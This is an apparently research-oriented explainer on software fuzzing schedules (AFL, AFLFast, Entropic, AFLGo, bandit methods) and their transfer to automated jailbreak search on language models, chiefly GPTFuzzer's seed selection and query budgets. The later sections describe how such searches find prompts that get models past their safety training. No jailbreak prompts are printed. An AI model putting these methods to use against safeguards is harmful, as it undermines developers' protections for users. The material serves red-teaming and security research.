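# Seed scheduling and coverage feedback from software fuzzing, applied to the search for attacks on language models

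## How coverage-guided fuzzing works and what a language model changes

Fuzzing is automated testing in which a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for failures, typically crashes. The word dates from 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues fed random characters to 88 Unix utilities because line noise had kept crashing programs during remote logins. Between 25% and 33% of the programs crashed or hung, as Ichikawa recounts in *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2025). Fuzzing is now routine. OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, covered more than 1,000 projects in March 2025.

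Most current fuzzers are coverage-guided. Coverage is the share of a defined set of units, usually pieces of the program's code, that the tests have reached so far. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and uses it to make more inputs. Since 2023, researchers have applied this idea to finding prompts that get a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The method transfers only partly, because a language model has almost no code branches that depend on what the prompt says, and researchers disagree about what should replace code coverage.

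### The fuzzing loop

Much of the later work on programs and language models starts from AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a fuzzer by Michal Zalewski. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) writes out AFL's loop as the short algorithm below.

1. The tester supplies one or more seeds, inputs that the fuzzer will alter to make new ones. For an image library these might be a few small image files. The stored set of seeds is the seed pool.
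2. A seed selection rule picks the next seed. AFL takes seeds in the order in which they joined the pool, but mostly skips any seed that is not the smallest and fastest way to reach some piece of code.
3. A power schedule sets the seed's energy, meaning the number of new inputs to make from it on this visit.
4. The fuzzer makes a mutant, a slightly changed copy of the seed. AFL flips bits, adds small numbers, and inserts or deletes blocks of data.
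5. The program runs on the mutant.
6. An oracle decides whether the run failed. For AFL a crash is a failure, and the crashing input goes into a separate output folder.
7. If the run did not crash, the retention rule applies: a mutant that reached new coverage joins the seed pool, and the fuzzer discards the rest. Steps 4 to 7 repeat until the energy runs out, and then the loop returns to step 2.

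*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines the oracle as a program that determines whether an execution violates a given security policy. The policy can cover failures other than crashes, including those of a language model, as long as the execution reveals the violation.

Testers classify fuzzers by how much they use of the program's internals. A black-box fuzzer uses only inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the code itself, usually by symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions along a path through the program, and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies them all. Grey-box fuzzers such as AFL sit in between. They don't analyse the code this way, but they insert recording code into the program (instrumentation) to trace the path of each run with little overhead. In Ichikawa's side-by-side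 comparison, the black-box and grey-box algorithms differ only in the function that assigns energy and the function that decides whether a non-crashing mutant is interesting enough to keep.

### How AFL records coverage

A basic block is a sequence of instructions with no jump inside it, and an edge is a transition from one block to another. AFL records edges, so it can distinguish a run that visits blocks A, B, C, D, E from one that visits A, B, D, C, E, even though both execute the same code. *Technical Details*, a description of AFL still included with its successor AFL++, says this matters because security flaws are more often associated with unexpected transitions than with merely reaching a new block.

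Tracking edges takes little computation. Each block gets a random number when the program is compiled. On entry to a block, the inserted code halves the previous block's number, combines it with the current block's number by exclusive-or (a bit-by-bit comparison), and adds one to the entry at that position in a 64-kilobyte table. The halving distinguishes a move from block A to block B from a move in the other direction. If A has the number 8 and B has the number 6, going from A to B adds one to entry 2, and going from B to A adds one to entry 11. Without the halving, both would add to entry 14. Unrelated edges sometimes share an entry by accident, which happens to about 7% of edges in a program with 10,000 branches. AFL allows this because a table so small takes only microseconds to check.

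The table also holds counts, which AFL sorts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. A mutant enters the seed pool if it takes an edge that no earlier run took, or if it moves an edge's count into a bucket that no earlier run reached. So a block that runs twice instead of once counts as new, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not. Without the buckets, every mutant that ran a loop a new number of times would enter the pool, and the pool would fill with near-duplicates.

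The choice of unit affects how much code a fuzzer reaches. AFL's documentation compares several retention rules on GNU patch, a utility that applies changes to text files. Starting from a dummy text file that reached 163 edges, blind fuzzing reached 265. Over a comparable number of cycles, keeping mutants that reached new blocks raised this to 1,130, keeping those with new edges to 2,070, and adding the buckets to 2,597. This is the tool developer's own test on one program, and the gap is much smaller with a better starting file. With a valid input file and only simple sequential mutations, blind fuzzing reached 1,409 edges and AFL's full rule reached 2,040, so coverage feedback helps most when the fuzzer has to discover the input format.

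### Why partial progress is worth keeping

A toy program shows where the gain comes from. It reads three characters.

```
if the first character is "b":
    if the second character is "a":
        if the third character is "d":
            crash
```

Each character can take 256 values, so a fuzzer that generates random inputs needs 256 × 256 × 256 tries on average, or about 16.8 million.

In this example, the fuzzer starts from the seed "xyz" and mutates a seed by replacing one randomly chosen character with a random value. If it never adds to its pool, it will never find the crash, because every mutant differs from "xyz" in at most one place. The chance of picking the first character and replacing it with "b" is 1/3 × 1/256, or 1 in 768. The resulting input, "byz", does not crash, but it takes the edge into the second condition, which no earlier input did, so the fuzzer keeps it under AFL's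 retention rule. The chance of then getting from "byz" to "baz" is also 1 in 768, as is the chance of getting from "baz" to "bad". The expected total is 3 × 768 = 2,304 mutants if the fuzzer always works on its newest seed, and 4,608 if it picks evenly among all the seeds it holds. Because the fuzzer keeps each input that passes another condition, the expected waiting times for the three changes add up, whereas the probabilities of making all three changes at once would multiply.

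Böhme and colleagues use a four-character version that crashes on "bad!". Random generation needs about 4 billion inputs to find the crash, while a coverage-guided fuzzer with a well-chosen power schedule needs about 4,000. In a talk on the efficiency of fuzzing, Böhme (2023) reported that the 4 billion random inputs took 6.3 seconds on his own machine, while plain coverage guidance, with seeds picked evenly, needed roughly 10,000 inputs and 150 microseconds. A white-box fuzzer would need only about three inputs, but it has to run a solver to generate them, and random generation is faster if the solver takes too long per input.

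The *Greybox Fuzzing* chapter of The Fuzzing Book, an online textbook with runnable code, runs a black-box and a grey-box fuzzer on the four-character program for 30,000 inputs each, starting from the seed "good". The black-box fuzzer covered two statements. The grey-box fuzzer covered four but had not yet produced the crash. Its final pool contained "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u", each meeting one more condition than the last. The book's mutations also insert and delete characters, and it applies several of them to each mutant, so the odds above do not apply.

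### Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token. One token is chosen and added to the sequence, and the computation repeats until a special end marker appears. The model has many layers of simple units, often called neurons, between its input and output. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

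Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further, often on human ratings of its answers, to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. This safety training does not always hold, and *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting safety "superficial and brittle". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) divides a jailbreak into a question, which is the harmful request, and a template, which is reusable text with a slot where a tester can insert different questions.

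Since the response is free text, a judge, which is either a classifier or a second language model, decides whether it counts as a failure. The usual measure of a search is its attack success rate, the share of test questions for which the judge records a failure. This rate means little without the query budget, the number of calls the search may make to the model under test. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026), which presents a fuzzer for language models, counts a question as a success only if the search gets a harmful response before the budget runs out.

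Yu and colleagues took AFL as their explicit model, and the parts line up closely.

| Step | AFL on a program | GPTFUZZER on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed pool | Input files | Jailbreak templates, at first written by people |
| Seed selection | Order of arrival, with many seeds skipped | A search rule that balances past success against variety |
| Energy | Often tens of thousands of mutants per visit | One mutant per visit |
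| Mutation | Changes to bits and bytes | Rewriting the template in similar or equivalent words |
| Execution | Run the program | Insert a question and send the prompt |
| Failure check | Crash | Verdict of the judge |
| Retention rule | New edge or new bucket | Verdict of the judge |

The last row shows where the two tools differ. AFL stores crashes separately and mutates inputs that did not crash but produced new coverage. GPTFUZZER keeps only successes to mutate. On the toy program, that would mean keeping "bad" and discarding "byz". The comparison is a little unfair, because a template that works for one question may fail on the next, so a single success can still be a step towards a template that works widely. Keeping only successes also seems to have been good enough at the time. Yu and colleagues report success rates above 90% against the ChatGPT and Llama-2 models of 2023, even when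 they started from templates that had failed. Those models had weaknesses close to the starting seeds. When weaknesses are further away, a rule that keeps only successes gives the search no partial progress to build on.

### Four mismatches

Code coverage carries almost no information about a neural network. A network is essentially a long series of matrix multiplications, and *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) points out that the branches in the underlying code depend mostly on the sizes of the matrices and hardly at all on their values. Two prompts on unrelated subjects therefore run broadly the same code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested networks for tasks such as image recognition and malware detection, and found that for most of them, one random input reached 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial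 exception because the groups of parameters they use depend on the input, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters every time (*Misrouter*, 2026).

So an unmodified AFL would keep its first few prompts and discard nearly everything after them. Counting raw activations would instead keep too many prompts, because almost any change of wording produces a new combination of activations. Odena and Goodfellow rejected that rule for this reason. AFL had a milder form of this problem with loop counts and solved it by grouping the counts into buckets. But AFL could use the program's edges as its unit of coverage and only had to coarsen the counts, whereas a fuzzer for language models has to define the unit as well.

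Outputs also vary from run to run. A model usually samples its next token from the computed probabilities, so the same prompt can draw a refusal once and an answer the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) notes that responses differ even when the prompt, model and decoding settings are held constant. For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, while changing the random number generator's starting value and the temperature, which controls how far sampling strays from the most likely token. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests drew at least two different verdicts among refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Part of this variation reflects unclear rules more than chance, since verdicts were far less stable on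 the 112 copyright-related requests than on any other category.

Larsen used bare requests with no jailbreak template around them. A fuzzer's mutants may well be less stable, because a search moves towards prompts that win compliance more often, and within each model those prompts also had less consistent verdicts. If the retention rule relies on a single run, it can keep a mutant that was merely lucky or discard one that would usually work. AFL handles unstable programs by running each new seed several times and checking whether the path changes. Doing the same on a language model multiplies the number of queries needed for every seed.

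The third mismatch is the time and money that each query takes. Böhme and colleagues observed that AFL often makes 80,000 mutants from one seed in about a minute, or less than a millisecond each. Other programs run more slowly, and Karamcheti, Mann and Rosenberg (2018) mention hundreds of inputs per second in *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling*. A language model generates its response token by token, and a commercial provider charges for it and limits the rate of requests. At one query per second, the 80,000 runs that AFL makes from a single seed would take about 22 hours. Sending queries in parallel would reduce the time but not the charge. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* therefore counts every request to the model under test against the budget, including those made only to explore.

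Grey-box fuzzing beat white-box fuzzing in practice largely because running a program took so little time that careful analysis of each input was not worthwhile. When running the target uses most of the resources, as it can with a language model, effort spent on a mutant before sending it can be worthwhile again, for instance screening candidates on a small local model.

Finally, identifying a harmful response takes interpretation, unlike detecting a crash. The judge has to decide whether a vague or half-finished answer counts, and it makes mistakes. In Larsen's study, two judges working from the same instructions disagreed on about one label in nine. AFL uses crashes to identify failures and coverage to choose seeds, so a mistake in one signal doesn't affect the other. GPTFUZZER uses the judge's verdict for both. If the judge wrongly marks a harmless response as a success, the prompt that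 produced it becomes a seed, and the search uses queries on prompts derived from it.

Because of these mismatches, a designer has to decide how to use a small number of queries well when each is slow and a single answer may be misleading. The designer also has to decide what to count as new, because one prompt is enough for complete code coverage and raw activations keep changing.

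## Seed selection and energy in software fuzzers

Software fuzzers also have to ration their runs, even though each run is quick. According to the notes on AFL that come with AFL++, the seed pool usually holds 1,000 to 10,000 seeds. AFL often spends about a minute on each seed, so a full pass through 10,000 would take about a week, and most of that week's mutants would repeat what earlier ones had done. Researchers have proposed many schedules that use the time better, which differ mainly in the evidence used to choose which seeds get more mutants.

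### AFL's favoured seeds and score

AFL shortens its pass through the seeds by marking some as favoured and mostly skipping the others. For each position in the coverage table, it compares the seeds that reach that position and picks the one with the lowest product of running time and file size. *AFL Internals*, a commentary on the source code, reproduces this calculation. The slides of *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* list the steps by which AFL then reduces the winners to a small set. It takes the first position not yet covered, adds that position's winner to the set, marks every position the winner reaches as covered, and repeats until no position is left.

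Suppose the pool holds three seeds. The first runs in 1 millisecond, is 200 bytes long and reaches edges 1, 2 and 3. The second takes 2 milliseconds, is 400 bytes long and reaches edges 2 and 3. The third takes 5 milliseconds, is 1,000 bytes long and reaches edges 3 and 4. Multiplying time by size gives 200, 800 and 5,000. For each edge, AFL picks the seed with the smallest product, so it picks the first seed for edges 1 to 3 and the third for edge 4, which no other seed reaches. It will mostly skip the second seed because it doesn't pick that seed for any edge.

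AFL uses a separate score to set a seed's energy, which is the number of mutants it makes from that seed. Seeds score higher if they run faster, cover more edges or joined the pool later. A late seed usually descends from several earlier ones, so it often reaches deeper into the program.

Neither rule uses the results of the seed's earlier mutations. If 80,000 mutants of a seed have produced nothing new, AFL still makes roughly 80,000 more on the next pass.

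### AFLFast: energy from path frequency

Böhme and colleagues built AFLFast, a modified AFL, to use that history. They first ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a utility that lists the symbols in a compiled program, and counted how many mutants took each path, meaning the full pattern of edges and count buckets in one run. About 30% of the paths had only one mutant, while 10% had between 1,000 and 100,000 each. The paths with the most mutants are often the ones that reject malformed input. In the paper's example, a mutant of a valid image has a 90% chance of being rejected as invalid, compared with 99.999% for a mutant of an invalid image, so the search drifts towards invalid files wherever it starts.

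They model this as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each state is a path, and p(i, j) is the probability that mutating the seed for path i gives an input that takes path j. Generating such an input takes 1/p(i, j) mutants on average, which is the energy the seed should ideally get.

In the program that crashes on the four-character input "bad!", finding each correct character takes 1,024 mutants on average. A fuzzer that makes 65,536 mutants on every visit to a seed makes about 262,000 in total, when about 4,000 would be ideal, because it keeps mutating each seed long after finding the next correct character.

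Smaller visits of equal size waste effort in another way. In a second example, the fuzzer starts from "ball", makes 512 mutants per visit, and takes seeds in the order they arrived. It makes 5,632 mutants before it finds the crash. Of these, 2,560 do not begin with "b", and only 256 follow the path for inputs that begin with "bad", which are one change away from the crash.

Nobody knows p(i, j) for a real program, so AFLFast works with two counts. The first, s, is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the seed. Energy starts low and doubles with each visit. Ten visits of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 mutants add up to 1,023, about what one step of the toy program needs, and the tester does not have to know that number beforehand. The second count, f, is the number of mutants so far that took the seed's path. Energy falls as f rises, since the search reaches a crowded path often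 enough anyway. The schedule, called FAST, is

```
energy = min( (α / β) × 2^s / f ,  M )
```

where α is the energy from AFL's own score, β is a constant greater than 1 that keeps early visits short, and M is a cap, about 160,000 mutants in AFL.

As an example, take two seeds with the same AFL score and let α/β be 100. Mutants have taken seed A's path 10 times and seed B's path 1,000 times. If those counts stayed fixed, the energies would be:

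| Earlier visits (s) | Seed A (f = 10) | Seed B (f = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 160 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 102 |
| 14 | 160,000 (cap) | 1,638 |
| 21 | 160,000 (cap) | 160,000 (cap) |

Seed A gets 100 times as much energy as B until A reaches the cap, and B reaches it seven visits later. In a real run, the count f grows. If three quarters of A's first ten mutants stay on A's path, as happens in the toy program for seeds on the "b" path, f rises to about 17 and the second visit makes 11 or 12 mutants instead of 20. The formula thus slows the growth of a seed's energy when its mutants keep following the seed's own path.

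AFLFast also changes seed selection. Among the favoured seeds, it first picks those it has chosen least often, and it breaks ties by picking the seed whose path the fewest mutants have followed.

Böhme and colleagues compared AFLFast with AFL on six programs from GNU binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs. They ran each fuzzer eight times, starting from an empty file. Each run lasted six hours, or 24 hours in a closer study of nm. After six hours, AFLFast had found about ten times as many unique crashes as AFL in one program and about a hundred times as many in nm. It found 30 in a third program where AFL found none, and neither fuzzer crashed the other three. These counts exaggerate the difference, because one bug can cause many crashes that AFL counts as unique. In nm, more than 1,200 of the crashes came from 12 bugs. AFLFast found eight of those bugs about seven times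 sooner than AFL on average, and it found four that AFL did not find in any 24-hour run.

A team of collaborators then ran AFL and AFLFast on 150 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, an automated bug-finding contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster than AFL on average. It found seven errors that AFL missed, but missed four that AFL found.

The column for seed B shows a weakness, because the seed's first four visits call for less than one mutant each. When much of the pool is in this position, the fuzzer makes many quick passes through it but tests very little, which fuzzer developers call cycle explosion. The visit count s then rises even though the visits have revealed almost nothing about the seed.

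Short passes also help because the fuzzer reaches new seeds almost immediately. Zalewski noticed this in AFLFast and adopted only the short passes, cutting AFL's time per seed by a factor of 20. In his one-hour runs on the programs zlib and patch, this simpler version did about as well as AFLFast. AFLFast's path counts did help over longer runs. Averaged over ten runs, AFLFast took 9 hours on the XML parser LibXML2 and 19.5 hours on the encryption library OpenSSL to find as many paths as the simpler version found in 24 hours.

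In the original comparison on nm, short visits of constant length similarly led for the first few hours, but FAST had found about 50% more unique crashes after 24 hours. AFL++ nevertheless uses the short constant visits by default and ranks them as more effective than FAST. FAST's advantage therefore seems to depend on the program and on a long run.

### Entropic: energy from information

A path that few mutants have taken may still have nothing new around it. Böhme, Manès and Cha (2020), in *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency*, estimate instead how much a seed's mutants reveal about the program. Their schedule, Entropic, extends LibFuzzer, another widely used grey-box fuzzer. It relies on Shannon's entropy, the average amount of information in one draw from a set of possible outcomes:

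```
H = − Σ p(i) × log p(i)
```

Here p(i) is the probability that a mutant shows behaviour i, such as taking a particular branch. A run usually takes many branches, so Entropic first rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The paper illustrates entropy with urns of coloured balls. An urn with three quarters white balls and one quarter black has an entropy of 0.56 (using natural logarithms), and an even split gives 0.69. An urn with three colours in shares of one quarter, one half and one quarter has an entropy of 1.04, so a draw from it carries the most information.

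Suppose the fuzzer has made 100 mutants from each of two seeds, and each mutant shows one behaviour. The first seed's mutants showed one behaviour 97 times and three others once each, giving an entropy of 0.17. The second seed's mutants showed four behaviours 25 times each, giving an entropy of 1.39, so the second seed gets more energy. LibFuzzer uses energy to set the probability of choosing a seed, whereas AFL uses it to set how many mutants to make each time it chooses a seed.

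That ranking is open to question. The second seed's four behaviours have all been seen many times, while the first seed is still turning up rare ones. A Good–Turing estimate, which infers the chance of a discovery from behaviours seen exactly once, would rank the first seed higher. The version submitted to LibFuzzer partly solves this problem. *Entropic*, the note that accompanies the code, explains that this version gives more weight to seeds that are informative about features that are rare across the whole run. If the second seed's behaviours were common across the run, they would no longer increase its energy.

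The argument for entropy rests on a theorem that applies when every input shows exactly one behaviour. Entropy then equals a sum over all discoveries in an endless run, where a discovery made after n tests adds 1/n, so early discoveries add more than late ones. The theorem assumes that the fuzzer's chance of producing each behaviour stays constant, but in a grey-box fuzzer the chances shift whenever a new seed joins the pool. Böhme, Manès and Cha reset the counts each time to correct their estimate for the fuzzer as a whole.

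Entropic's evaluation covered more than 250 open-source programs with 60 million lines of code and used over two years of processor time. It was much broader than AFLFast's, which covered six binutils programs. For most programs in the Fuzzer Test Suite, a standard set of test programs, Entropic reached the same coverage as LibFuzzer in less than half the time.

However, Entropic's basic estimate is unreliable for new seeds. It is undefined for a seed with no mutants, and it is zero after one mutant with one behaviour, which makes the seed look worthless. A scheduler has to give each new seed a starting value, then generate enough mutants from it to replace that value with an estimate based on observed behaviour.

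### Bandit schedulers: energy from past success

AFLFast and Entropic both use a fixed formula to turn counts into energy. Another group of schedulers treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Playing the machine that has paid best so far earns the most if the gambler's estimates are right, but playing the others may reveal a better one. A fuzzer can treat each seed as a machine and each mutant that reaches new coverage as a win.

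The definition of a win makes a large difference. Woo and colleagues built an early scheduler of this kind for black-box fuzzing, which set a seed's energy by whether the seed had already exposed a crash. Böhme and colleagues objected that this biases the fuzzer towards more crashes from known errors.

*EcoFuzz* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied a bandit model to AFL because AFL spends too much energy on seeds whose paths many inputs already take, and cannot adjust during a run. It used a variant of the adversarial bandit, in which the odds may change between rounds. This suits fuzzing because a seed becomes less productive once the fuzzer has found the new paths near it. Yue and colleagues reported 12 vulnerabilities in GNU binutils and other software. In later tests on nine real-world programs, EcoFuzz found about 2.4 times as many unique vulnerabilities as AFL, but somewhat fewer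 than AFL++, which combines many other improvements.

EcoFuzz and AFLFast each have two constants that the tester must set before the run, and the best values probably differ from program to program. Thompson sampling, a bandit method that researchers have used to choose both seeds and mutations, needs less tuning. It keeps a probability distribution over each option's success rate, draws one random value from every distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with few trials has a wide distribution, so it still gets picked sometimes. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule has a similar effect because it adds a bonus for options with few trials.

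When every trial either succeeds or fails, a Beta distribution over an option's success rate can be updated by adding the number of successes to its first parameter and the number of failures to its second. An option can start from Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 2 successes and 8 failures it becomes Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 0.25. If there were instead 20 successes and 80 failures, it would become Beta(21, 81), with a mean of 0.21 and a much narrower spread.

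Karamcheti and colleagues applied this to AFL's 16 mutation operators and left its seed selection unchanged. In standard AFL, a single mutant can combine up to 128 mutations, so it is hard to tell which operator made it succeed. They therefore fixed the number of mutations per mutant at four, which had worked slightly better than AFL's random number in two-hour trials on a separate set of programs.

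They then ran four fuzzers for 24 hours on 75 Cyber Grand Challenge programs. Thompson sampling found, on average, 93% as many paths as the best fuzzer on each program, and it recorded 1,336 unique crashes. AFL without its fixed opening sequence of mutations found 84% as many paths and recorded 780 crashes, while standard AFL found 63% and recorded 554. The fourth fuzzer, which used fixed operator probabilities learned from 75 other programs, found 87% and recorded 766 crashes, so adapting to the program at hand seems to have helped.

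The results were less conclusive on LAVA-M, a set of four programs with artificially inserted bugs. Karamcheti and colleagues point to the small sample and the artificial bugs as possible reasons. Those bugs appear only when four bytes of the input match a particular value, and an operator's record of reaching new code is probably a poor predictor of whether it will produce that value.

*Ensemble Fuzzing with Dynamic Resource Scheduling and Multidimensional Seed Evaluation* (2025) uses a bandit at a higher level, to divide computing resources among several complete fuzzers, and reassigns them every round.

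### AFLGo: energy from distance to a target

Sometimes a tester wants to test one part of a program, for example to check a recent change or reproduce a reported crash. AFLGo, another extension of AFL, gives more energy to seeds that come closer to a chosen target.

When the program is compiled, AFLGo computes the distance from every basic block to the target, using a graph of which functions call which and a graph of the jumps inside each function. A seed's distance is the average over the blocks it executes. AFLGo then rescales the seed distances so that the nearest seed in the pool has d = 0 and the farthest has d = 1. *Hawkeye*, a paper on a later directed fuzzer, describes this as turning the question of reaching a target into an optimisation problem.

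Always choosing the nearest seed would be risky. It may be close to the target on the graph, but on a route that no input can complete, while a longer route is open. AFLGo therefore uses simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts many poor moves at first and fewer as a number called the temperature falls:

```
T = 20^(−t / tx)
p = (1 − d) × (1 − T) + 0.5 × T
energy = AFL's energy × 2^(10p − 5)
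```

Here t is the time since the start, and tx is the time at which the tester wants the fuzzer to switch from mainly exploring to mainly exploiting. At the start, T is 1 and p is 0.5 for every seed, so each seed keeps its AFL energy. If tx is 40 minutes, then after 10 minutes the nearest seed gets about 6 times its AFL energy and the farthest gets about 16%. After 40 minutes the multipliers are 27 and 1/27, and their limits are 32 and 1/32.

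AFLGo's developers tried to reproduce ten known vulnerabilities, three in the image library LibPNG and seven in binutils. They ran AFLGo and AFL 20 times each, for eight hours, with tx set to seven hours. AFLGo was about 3 to 11 times faster on LibPNG and usually 1.5 to 2 times faster on binutils. It did worse on two binutils bugs. It took 93 seconds on average to reproduce one, against 59 for AFL, and reproduced the other in 5 of its 20 runs, against 7 for AFL.

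The annealing schedule probably doesn't explain all of this gain. AFLGo reproduced seven of the ten bugs within about 11 minutes on average. With tx set to seven hours, the formula gives even the nearest seed only about 1.3 times its normal energy at 11 minutes. The elevenfold gain was on a bug that AFLGo reproduced in 26 seconds, when the extra energy was about 1%. The runs show that AFLGo is often faster than AFL, but they are weak evidence that its switch from exploring to exploiting helps.

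The distance measure also has gaps. When the developers used AFLGo to test code changes, it reached 223 of 810 changed blocks that the existing tests had missed. More than half of the changed blocks were reachable only through calls or jumps whose destinations are computed at run time, which the graphs omit. Distance also does not account for the order of events. A use-after-free bug, for example, occurs when a program releases a piece of memory and then uses it. *Binary-level Directed Fuzzing for Use-After-Free Vulnerabilities* therefore replaces the general distance with one that favours routes through both the allocation and the release, and selects seeds partly by whether they reach the targets in the right order.

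*MC2 Rigorous and Efficient Directed Greybox Fuzzing* later reported an average 134-fold improvement over earlier directed fuzzers on two benchmarks. It uses a randomised search designed to reach the target in as few queries as possible.

### What each schedule needs

Whether a schedule can work on a language model depends first on whether the tester can supply its inputs.

| Schedule | Input |
|---|---|
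| AFL's score | Running time, file size, edges reached and time of discovery |
| FAST | Number of visits to the seed, and number of mutants that took its path |
| Entropic | How often each seed's mutants show each behaviour |
| EcoFuzz and Thompson sampling | Success or failure of each attempt |
| AFLGo | Distance from each seed to a chosen target |

Bandit methods are the easiest to transfer, because a judge or a retention rule can mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

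A poor choice of coverage unit in a language model fuzzer can make FAST and Entropic ineffective. If every differently worded response counts as a new path, f stays near 1 for all seeds, and FAST can't distinguish common paths from rare ones. If all refusals count as one path, every seed that drew a refusal has the same very large f and gets almost no energy, even if it came close to working.

AFLGo uses the program's code to calculate how far a run is from the target, even when the run never reaches it. A language model's code offers no comparable way to calculate how far a refusal is from compliance. Someone designing a search for attacks would need to measure partial progress another way, using the response or the model's activations.

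The schedules also need different amounts of data. With 1,000 queries and 100 seeds, each seed gets ten attempts on average. Thompson sampling can start to adjust after the first few results, but ten mutants give only a rough estimate of entropy, and FAST could double a seed's energy only a few times before the queries ran out.

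## Seed selection and query budgets in language model fuzzers

Yu and colleagues released GPTFuzzer in 2023, and the same team published a revised version as *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Most later fuzzers for language models either extend GPTFuzzer or use it as a baseline. GPTFuzzer has two modes, which allocate queries differently.

In single-question mode, the fuzzer looks for a template that works on one harmful question. Testing each mutant takes one query, and the search ends at the first success or after 500 queries. In multi-question mode, it looks for templates that work on as many questions as possible. It tests each new template on 100 questions, so a budget of 50,000 queries allows only 500 mutants. The seed pool starts with 77 human-written templates, so an equal split would give each one six or seven mutants.

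The templates differ greatly in how well they work. When Yu and colleagues tried all 77 on 100 questions against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, 47 of the templates failed on every question. A seed selection rule has to identify the productive templates from only a few results for each.

### Four selection rules

GPTFuzzer offers four rules for choosing the next seed. Random selection gives every seed the same chance, and round robin takes the seeds in turn. Only the other two rules use the results of earlier mutants.

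UCB, the bandit rule that adds a bonus for options with few trials, picks the seed with the highest score:

```
score = r + c × √( 2 ln N / (n + 1) )
```

Here r is the seed's average reward, n is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen it, N is the number of choices so far, and the constant c sets the size of the bonus. In multi-question mode, a mutant's reward is the share of the 100 questions on which it succeeds.

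Suppose c is 0.5 and the fuzzer has made 100 choices. One seed has an average reward of 0.30 after 40 choices, and another has 0.10 after 3 choices. Their scores are

```
0.30 + 0.5 × √( 9.21 / 41 ) = 0.30 + 0.24 = 0.54
0.10 + 0.5 × √( 9.21 / 4 )  = 0.10 + 0.76 = 0.86
```

UCB picks the seed with the lower average because three attempts are too few to judge it by. If its average stayed at 0.10, UCB would pick it nine times in a row before returning to the other seed. A seed the fuzzer had never chosen would score 1.52, so the fuzzer tries new seeds quickly.

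Yu and colleagues worried that UCB would still concentrate on too few seeds. An early success raises a seed's average, so the fuzzer selects it more often and the pool fills with its descendants. They designed MCTS-Explore, the fourth rule, to spread the search more widely.

MCTS-Explore is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that many game-playing programs use to decide which moves to examine. The original templates are children of a common root, and each successful mutant is a child of the template it came from. To choose a seed, the fuzzer starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest UCB score until it reaches a template with no children, which it mutates. It then adds the mutant's reward to the record of every template on the path, so a template also gets credit for its descendants.

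In its plain form, this search never mutates a template that already has children, however good that template is, and it can keep going deeper into one branch. MCTS-Explore makes two changes to address these problems.

After each move, the search now stops with probability p and mutates the template it has reached. In the 2024 version, p is 0.1, so a search heading for a template five levels below the root has a 34% chance of stopping at one of the four templates in between.

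The other change reduces the reward for long family lines:

```
reward = max( reward − α × path length , β )
```

This applies only to mutants that succeed at least once. The path length includes the root, α is 0.1, and the floor β is 0.2. A mutant that succeeds on 60 of the 100 questions earns 0.4 if its parent is an original template, 0.3 if its parent is one generation further down, and 0.2 in every later generation.

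Because of the floor, a mutant of an original template receives 0.2 whether it succeeds on 1 question or on 40, so the search can't distinguish weak templates from fairly good ones. This may matter little in practice, since Yu and colleagues found that performance stayed fairly stable for β from 0 to 0.5.

### How much the rule matters

Both versions of the paper compare the rules in multi-question mode against Llama-2-7B-Chat, with all 77 starting templates and 50,000 queries. The 2024 version used harder questions, on which none of the 77 templates had worked, and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives the attack success rate of the best template and the share of questions on which at least one of the five best templates succeeded.

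| Rule | Best template, 2023 | Best five, 2023 | Best template, 2024 | Best five, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 55% | 34% | 56% |
| Round robin | 29% | 59% | 29% | 57% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% | 54% | 82% |
| Plain tree search | not tested | not tested | 50% | 78% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% | 58% | 85% |

Selection rules that learn from past rewards beat random selection and round robin by 16 to 32 percentage points, and the pattern is nearly the same in both papers.

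The evidence that MCTS-Explore beats UCB is weaker. It leads by three to six points, and its results in the 2024 runs had a standard deviation of 3.0 points for the best template and 3.6 for the best five. If UCB varied as much, the lead would be about twice its standard error for the best template and one and a half times for the best five. This suggests that MCTS-Explore is better, but five runs are too few to be sure. Plain tree search did slightly worse than UCB, so the tree does not seem to help without MCTS-Explore's two changes.

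The starting pool of seeds can matter as much as the selection rule. In single-question mode, Yu and colleagues attacked the 46 questions on which no human-written template had worked. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 43 of them when it started from all 77 templates, using an average of 178 queries per question. With only the five best templates, it succeeded on all 46 and averaged 22 queries per question.

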